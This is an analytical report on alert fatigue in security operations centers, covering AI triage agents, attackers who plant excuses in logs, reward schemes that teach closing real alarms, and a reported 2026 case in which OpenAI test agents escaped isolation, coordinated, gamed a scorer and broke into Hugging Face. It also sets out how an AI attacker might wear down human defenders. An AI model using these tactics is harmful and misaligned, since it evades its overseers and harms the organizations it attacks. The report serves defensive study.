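In a real security operations center, attacks cause a much smaller share of alarms than the 18% in the main test. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites a measurement at one large organization, where about 0.01% of daily alarms were linked to real attacks. If AIDA's error rates stayed the same there, it would escalate about 117 harmless alarms out of every 10,000, along with the single real one. Analysts would have a far shorter queue, but more than 99% of it would be false alarms that still looked like attacks after AIDA investigated them.

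*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) had earlier divided triage among several agents differently. Its system sends each alarm through one or more of seven set investigation routines and escalates the alarm if any routine's findings warrant it. The researchers tested it on records of investigations from working security operations centers, which are more realistic than a replayed scenario. Some of them work for Fluency Security, a security company.

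CORTEX scored 0.78 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the precision of escalations with the share of important alarms caught. A single agent with the same tools scored 0.66. The false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, though the paper's definition leaves it unclear whether this rate counts unnecessary escalations or wrongly closed alarms. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alarm, compared with 45 seconds for the single agent. AIDA scored 0.958 on F1, but it was tested on different alarms, so the scores do not show which system is better.

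Neither system faced an attacker who provoked alarms to mislead it. ALERT-BENCH replays a fixed recording, so its attacker cannot react to the agent's verdicts. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA may make mistakes when evidence is "adversarially influenced", and Wei and colleagues list planted instructions as a possible weakness of CORTEX. Both studies also scored each alarm separately, so their results cannot show whether a month of induced alarms would change how a company uses the agent.

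### When the company cannot investigate everything

An investigation by AIDA costs about 11 cents and takes 13 seconds. At that price, a large organization with 17,000 alarms a week would pay about $1,850 a week to investigate them all. An attacker who induced one alarm every ten minutes would add about $110 a week. A patient attacker is therefore unlikely to exhaust the budget, which gives AIDA an advantage over human analysts.

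Investigating every alarm becomes expensive during a flood. The recorded flood that Tedesco and Aickelin used produced about 300,000 alarms in 80 seconds, and investigating all of them would cost about $33,000. Companies therefore need a cheaper system to choose which alarms reach the agent. In *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026), a trained filter decides which network traffic goes to the language model. In Canale's simulated company, simpler software reduced about 420,000 events a day to 85 alarms for the model.

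The filter that Canale recommends gives less weight to rules that fire often. If s is the score of a suspicious event and f is the number of times a day its rule fires, then

weight = s / (1 + f/10)

A rule that fires 30 times a day has a quarter of its full weight, and one that fires 90 times has a tenth. This keeps noisy rules from swamping the analysts, but it also means the filter discounts those rules' real alarms along with the false ones. One of the simulated rules flagged programs that the company had never run before. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the filter went from catching 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs to catching 5%.

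Ordinary software installations have been shown to cause the loss of detection, at least in simulation, but it is conjecture that an attacker could cause it on purpose. The attacker would have to set off the same rule many times a day, which is hard from outside when the rule concerns new programs and easier when it concerns network traffic. A separate detector that classified each program by its contents caught 95% of these attacks, because its results did not depend on how many other programs were new.

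Each investigation also has its own search limit. AIDA allows five searches per round and at most three rounds. An attacker might fill the records with irrelevant activity so that the agent uses up its searches before it finds anything important, but neither benchmark tested this.

### Learning that a kind of alarm is harmless

If a company's agent learns from its analysts' earlier verdicts, it is vulnerable in the same way as a detector that retrains on poisoned data. After analysts close many false alarms of one kind, the agent may learn to close a real one too.

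Canale's experiments show how training can make a model close alarms too readily. He trained a small language model on 1,208 labeled alarms, first by having it imitate correct answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. He left ten types of attack out of the training. After the imitation stage, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alarms from those types. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. A second round of imitation instead reduced the figure to 13%.

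He suspects the reward scheme, which gave the model 1 point for closing a false alarm and took away 1 for closing a real one. Sending an alarm to an analyst earned half a point if it was real and nothing if it was false. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. In the earlier example, where stopping an attack was worth 500 times the cost of a false alarm, responding was worthwhile whenever p was above about 0.2%. A company that rewarded its agent this way would train it to close alarms that are well worth a response.

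All the labels in this experiment were correct, and no attacker influenced them. An attacker could plausibly use induced alarms to add misleading examples, but Canale did not test this.

Agents that keep notes between investigations could also pick up false beliefs without any retraining. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists such "memory poisoning" among the risks of AI agents. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tracks how planted content persists when an agent retrieves it later and spreads when the agent copies it into new notes. The benchmark does not cover alarms, so it applies to triage only by analogy.

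Wei and colleagues gave CORTEX no memory of previous alarms, so it can't learn from them that an alarm is harmless. It also can't notice by itself that the same door has set off six alarms in one evening, so a person or another program has to count them.

### Cover stories in the evidence

Much of what a triage agent reads comes from the attacker, who chooses file names and the wording of requests. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that text planted in logs could mislead an older, small language model, and that simple defenses reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

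In Canale's tests, direct orders to the model to treat an event as harmless almost never worked. Plausible excuses, such as a claim that the activity was authorized maintenance, worked much better. He had a second AI system write these excuses and try again after seeing each verdict. Google's small Gemini model closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. With the excuses, it closed 22% of the rest on the first attempt and 56% within eight. The larger Gemini 4 closed 17% of its remaining cases after one attempt and no more after further tries.

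This shows that false explanations can get a real attack past an agent. However, most attackers would not see each verdict, so they would lack the feedback that made repeated attempts useful. This attack is also evasion rather than alarm fatigue, because it needs no earlier false alarms. An attacker would come closer to alarm fatigue by wording harmless events to look dangerous, so that the agent escalates them and the extra alerts tire the analysts, much as RedHerring discredits a detector. Canale did not try this.

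### The people who own the response

An AI agent can investigate alarms without tiring, but its owner can still lose patience with its mistakes. However carefully the agent investigates, isolating the wrong computer still disrupts the company's work, and a manager can still take away the agent's authority to act.

Canale compared automatic containment with a process in which a person reviewed every alarm. The automatic version contained 17 attacks with a median delay of 8.9 minutes, while the human reviewers contained 32 but took 28.7 minutes. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, two targeted harmless activity. The simulated company had only 200 employees but faced about 49 attacks a day. A real company of that size would face far fewer, so wrong actions could easily outnumber right ones.

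The wrong actions have therefore been observed, though only in a simulation. It is still conjecture that an attacker could provoke enough of them to make defenders switch off the automatic response.

Canale's remedy limits in advance which alarms the model may close. Alarms with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. Of the 127 attacks the detectors found over three simulated periods, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it closed four attacks. The whole system found only 17% of attacks of types that had not been used to tune the rules, mostly because the detectors missed them.

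A rule that sends the most serious alarms to people protects against the model's mistakes, but it also gives an attacker a way around the model. An attacker who can trigger high-risk alarms could still tire out the analysts who review them. A company with such a rule would need to watch for unexplained rises in those alarms in particular.

### How much companies let these systems do

The available figures for 2026 show more about how many companies use AI for this work than about how much authority they give it. In a survey of 250 professionals commissioned by Prophet Security and reported by Davison, 40% said their organizations used AI in the daily work of their security operations centers, and another 56% said theirs were testing or evaluating it. A company in the first group might let AI close alarms on its own or only have it write summaries.

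Independent interviews suggest the limited uses are more common. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but rejected them for central decisions such as analyzing an incident. As they delegated more, their main worry shifted from false alarms to missing attacks because they relied too much on the model. An analyst who approves a model's decisions to close alarms all day could become as careless as someone approving permission prompts. Many also felt competition left them little choice but to adopt the technology. The sample is small, and everyone in it already had experience with language models, so the wider profession may be more cautious.

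It is unclear whether companies now ignore fewer alarms. Respondents to the Prophet survey said that 28% of alarms went uninvestigated on average, and 40% said their organizations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they lacked the staff to investigate the resulting alarms. The headline of Davison's article says that more alarms are being ignored as AI use grows, but a figure from a single year cannot show a trend. Prophet also has a commercial interest in a large backlog.

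AI tools are also adding false alarms. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), an article based on a security provider's own data, examined 16.9 million alarms and attributed 0.43% of them to employees' use of AI. The number of these alarms rose by 685% between February and June 2026. About 94% were noise, and 0.02% came from real attacks. Many came from coding agents, which read stored passwords and open network connections much as an intruder would. An administrator tired of these alarms might exempt the coding agents, and an intruder who gained control of one would then be exempt too.

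## Whether a patient AI attacker could wear down pre-delegated defenses

Companies authorize automatic responses in advance because some intruders spread through a network in under a minute. An alarm-fatigue attacker spends weeks trying to get people to switch off these responses, the only ones fast enough to stop the real attack. An AI system might do both stages well, provoking a false alarm every few days for months without getting bored and then carrying out the real attack in seconds.

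The argument that this would work has six premises:

1. An AI system can provoke alarms cheaply.
2. It can make them look unrelated and innocent.
3. It can wait as long as the tactic takes.
4. Defenders will put the alarms down to faults.
5. Defenders will loosen the response and leave it loosened until the attack.
6. No other defense will stop the attack.

The attack needs all six premises to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the attack would succeed about 26% of the time. A human intruder might not spend months on those odds, but an AI system could try ten organizations at once and, if the results were independent, have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each premise had a 50% chance, the attack would succeed at a given organization only 1.6% of the time, but 100 independent attempts would still give a 79% chance of at least one success. The 80%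 and 50% figures are invented. The more important questions are whether each attempt takes few resources and whether failure at one organization leaves the others unwarned.

None of the incident reports discussed below describes an AI system that set off alarms to tire defenders. The closest description is a hypothetical one by Rammurthy, the chief executive of the security company eScan, who wrote in the *Financial Express* that attackers could trigger hundreds of false alarms over days and weeks until staff stopped responding. He named no victim, and people could carry out the attack he described as easily as an AI could.

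### Many addresses, one exclusion

Setting off a harmless alarm should cost an AI agent very little. The triage system AIDA investigates an alarm for about 11 cents, and provoking one probably takes no more computing than investigating it.

The attacker can also appear to be many different people. Rosenthal and colleagues' 2004 list of adversaries included one that raises alarms until administrators ignore them. They assumed an attacker with a million internet addresses, where anything learned through one address was immediately available to all the others. They were thinking of networks of hijacked computers, so this part of the threat long predates AI agents. An AI system could add variety by setting off each alarm with a different plausible accident.

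But varying the alarms makes it harder to get the defender to loosen the response. If 50 alarms come from 50 unrelated sources, no single exclusion will stop them, so the defender has to raise the threshold or switch the response off for everyone. More people will examine a decision like that. An attacker who wants a quiet exclusion has to give the alarms something in common, and an investigator can use that same feature to connect them. The second and fifth premises are therefore in tension, even for a cleverer attacker.

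Rosenthal and colleagues suggested limiting how fast a system accepts newcomers, or requiring newcomers to give something in exchange for entry. A company can do this with customer accounts, but it has less control over strangers who send packets to its public website.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

The best evidence that easily produced AI output can make a defender pull back comes from the curl project, where nobody seems to have wanted that result. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations by its maintainers' estimate. The project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported security weaknesses. Each report worked much like an alarm, because a maintainer had to investigate it by hand.

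Junk bug reports, many of them AI-written, surged during 2025 and early 2026. In a mid-January issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, curl's founder Stenberg (2026) described seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs but none identified a vulnerability, and the team took a good while to work through them. The project had already received twenty reports in 2026. Later that month, *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* confirmed that the project was closing its bug bounty.

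The maintainers stopped the payments but still accepted reports, at first through GitHub. Fewer reports were arriving by the 12 February newsletter, but Stenberg could not yet tell whether this would last, and some AI-written junk had already reached the new inbox. He soon decided the move to GitHub had been a mistake. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he announced that from 1 March the project would again take reports through its old platform, HackerOne, still without rewards.

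Closing the bug bounty gave honest researchers less reason to examine curl, which weakens a defense that depends on outsiders. But the people sending junk reports presumably wanted the money, so the closure hurt them too. The maintainers also knew what was wrong with the reports, whereas an alarm-fatigue attacker needs the defender to think a fault is causing the false alarms. The case therefore supports the premise about cost but provides little evidence for the others.

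In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem, although almost every report now used AI. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the number of reports had doubled again, and about 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability. When someone asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That may understate the effect of ending the rewards, since people who sent junk for money no longer had a reason to. Either way, better AI tools raised the share of valid reports and left the maintainers with more to read. They now have less reason to distrust reports, but they could still be overloaded.

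### Persistent agents at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both limits.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task to take part in experiments whose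 results would help the others.

An alarm-fatigue campaign could use all of this, with expendable agents setting off the alarms while others recorded how each defender reacted. The agents in July, though, were trying to get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

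OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the scorer but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents reasoned explicitly about deceiving the scorer, so a plan to exhaust the security staff would probably have left some trace in their reasoning too. This is not conclusive, because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they say are often unreliable, and they do not report looking for this tactic.

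Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity". The company published it before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and did not explain what the decoys were or whom they might have misled. If the decoys only hid the attack, they would count as flooding rather than alarm fatigue.

The agents weren't patient either. They used one of OpenAI's shared services so heavily that it failed on 4 July, which drew responders' attention, and they sent the most messages on the day they broke into Hugging Face. An attacker who wants its activity to be mistaken for a fault needs to do much less and work much more slowly. Neither report gives an example of agents holding back for weeks so that staff would stop paying attention.

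The agents also misunderstood the defense. Within hours they had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they put enormous effort into defeating that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never implemented one. The thief in Athens made the opposite mistake when he took silence to mean that the motion sensors were off. An attacker that cannot see the defense may spend months wearing down the wrong part of it, and even a thousand agents that share notes can all make the same mistake.

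In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, leaving most of the work to the AI. The group used automation for speed and scale, and the report does not describe deliberately provoked alarms. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An AI system that made similar errors might wrongly tell its operator that a defense had been loosened.

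### How OpenAI and Hugging Face handled the alarms

OpenAI had warnings around late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI describes three alarms that followed.

| Date in 2026 | What set off the alarm | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
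| 5 July | Trouble with the shared service that had failed the night before | Found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | Investigated, stopped the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The 27 June alarm came two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to its true source and still let the test continue. This doesn't look like fatigue, because OpenAI mentions no series of earlier false alarms. It was more like the benign triggers that analysts routinely dismiss, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

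This supports a weaker version of the fourth premise. A familiar reason for the activity is enough, even if defenders don't believe their equipment is broken. An attacker who can supply that reason may not have to wear defenders down.

The warnings also stayed with separate teams. One team saw a message board in May and the responders came across it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

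At Hugging Face, software that uses a language model to sort alarms flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, a security company's reading of Hugging Face's own timeline, says the defenses blocked numerous attempts over several days and nobody reacted. When the software recognized the attack, it failed to get the staff's attention. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches a person within minutes on any day.

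Those blocked attempts suggest that defenders can stop paying attention even without false alarms. Each alarm was for a real attempt that an automatic response had blocked, so it seemed to need no answer. The agents kept trying until something got through, although nobody at Hugging Face had loosened any defenses.

Kaspersky estimates that an AI agent can try 500 routes where a human would try five. If so, better AI attackers may have less use for alarm fatigue, since wearing down one defense is slow compared with testing hundreds of others. Axios reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder who could use such credentials against the sensors would have little reason to spend a month provoking false alarms, though Axios doesn't report that the agents used them this way.

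The tactic is still useful where the other routes are closed, for instance at a company that repairs weaknesses quickly and isolates suspicious machines within seconds. Even there, the sixth premise is hard to satisfy. OpenAI concluded that companies need several independent controls, so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once. The attacker would have to provoke a separate series of false alarms from each independent detector and tire out each detector's owner.

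### What waiting costs an AI system

An AI agent doesn't get impatient, but it may not exist for long. Many of the July agents' runs ended early on the 12th, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. By 25 July, OpenAI had ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. An attacker who rents a model from a company can lose the account at any time, or find that a new version behaves differently. A campaign that needs six quiet months is unlikely to succeed if the system's developer is trying to find it or is about to replace it.

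But notes can outlast the agent that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to a service inside OpenAI. A patient campaign could perhaps work the same way, with each agent reading what earlier agents had learned about a defender. A person directing the campaign could also pass that knowledge from one agent to the next. If that person ran an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, no provider could cut off access.

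The messages on the board allowed outside investigators to reconstruct much of what the agents had done. An attacker's careful records of how fifty companies respond to false alarms would also be evidence against it, if anyone found them.

Defenders would gain most by sharing what they find with one another. In the earlier example, each induced alarm carried a 1% risk of being traced, so an attacker who induced 11 had a 90% chance of not being traced. If an AI system does this at ten companies, its chance at each is still 90%, but its chance of leaving no trace at any of them is 0.99 to the power of 110, or about 33%. Running many attacks at once helps the attacker only while the companies don't share their findings, because if they do, one discovery can spoil all ten campaigns.

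Companies often don't realize that their incidents are connected. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, not knowing that its own agents were involved. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Deliberately provoked false alarms leave no evidence as distinctive as those credentials for companies to compare. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving and wants companies to track them systematically. Such a register would be more likely to record break-ins than a sensor that went off eleven times for no known reason, because few companies would think to report that.

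### Whether AI defenders can keep up

Hugging Face offers the most practical argument for optimism. It used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days it would have expected. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that ordinary measures, such as reducing the number of exposed systems and rehearsing the response, still decide the outcome, and calls the incident early evidence that they work against AI attackers. Sophos, which sells such defenses, seems to be judging them generously, since the attacking agents had administrator access at Hugging Face within 13 hours.

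The programmer Simon Willison was less reassured. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) concluded that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find a weakness if there is one. He also quoted Hugging Face's warning about "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

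Hugging Face's analysis also ran into false alarms of another kind. The company first sent its records to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and advised other companies to have one ready, though it said this was not an argument against the filters. Still, a defender in a hurry had bypassed a safeguard without anyone trying to make that happen.

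Defenders against alarm fatigue need memory more than speed, because the induced alarms arrive slowly. The attack works if defenders forget last month's false alarms, or remember them only as a reason to trust the sensor less. An AI system could re-examine them at little expense. At 11 cents each, reviewing a year of false alarms would cost about $28 for the company with 21 a month, and about $49,000 for an organization with 8,600 a week. Those figures cover judging each alarm separately, and looking for connections among them would cost more. But a human team would almost never attempt such a search, so here AI probably helps the defender more than the attacker.

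A thorough investigation is still expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI gave them free, to study some 1,300 agent transcripts and run related experiments. That is about $300 per transcript, including the experiments, and companies are unlikely to spend that much on every odd alarm.

Rammurthy recommends watching for unusual patterns of alarms, checking alarms against independent sources, and keeping human judgment in the decision. The first two are well suited to countering a slow campaign. Human judgment is harder to fit into a response that has to fire within seconds. But the attacker needs the company to loosen that response, and people can take as long as they like over that decision, even when attacks are fast.

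### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI reversed the choice its staff had made on 27 June. Software now monitors the agents' reasoning and actions and pages staff about the most serious signs of trouble. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but METR did not check this claim.

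The rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it also creates a response that false alarms can wear down. Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing and staff time, and stopping a real break-out saves $50 million. By the break-even rule, pausing is worthwhile even if only one alarm in a thousand is real. After the fifth pause in a month, researchers with a deadline may disagree. The obvious request would be to exempt hacking tests because they set off so many alarms, but the agents escaped during those tests.

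Unlike other defenders, a developer can link each alarm to a particular run, read the agent's reasoning and repeat the run to see what happens. The developer could therefore observe an agent that was provoking alarms on purpose to mislead it. However, Wijk and colleagues found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so those records are not perfectly safe. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use.

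An AI system might also come to exploit tired staff without planning to. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not meant to touch, and that one training run produced more of this behavior as it went on. Suppose staff pause the agent runs whose alarms worry them and let the others finish. Only finished runs earn a reward, so training would favor whatever kinds of misbehavior the staff had grown used to dismissing. This is conjecture, and nothing OpenAI has published shows it happening. A developer could guard against it by withholding rewards from every run with an unexplained alarm, but would lose some good training data each time the alarm was false.
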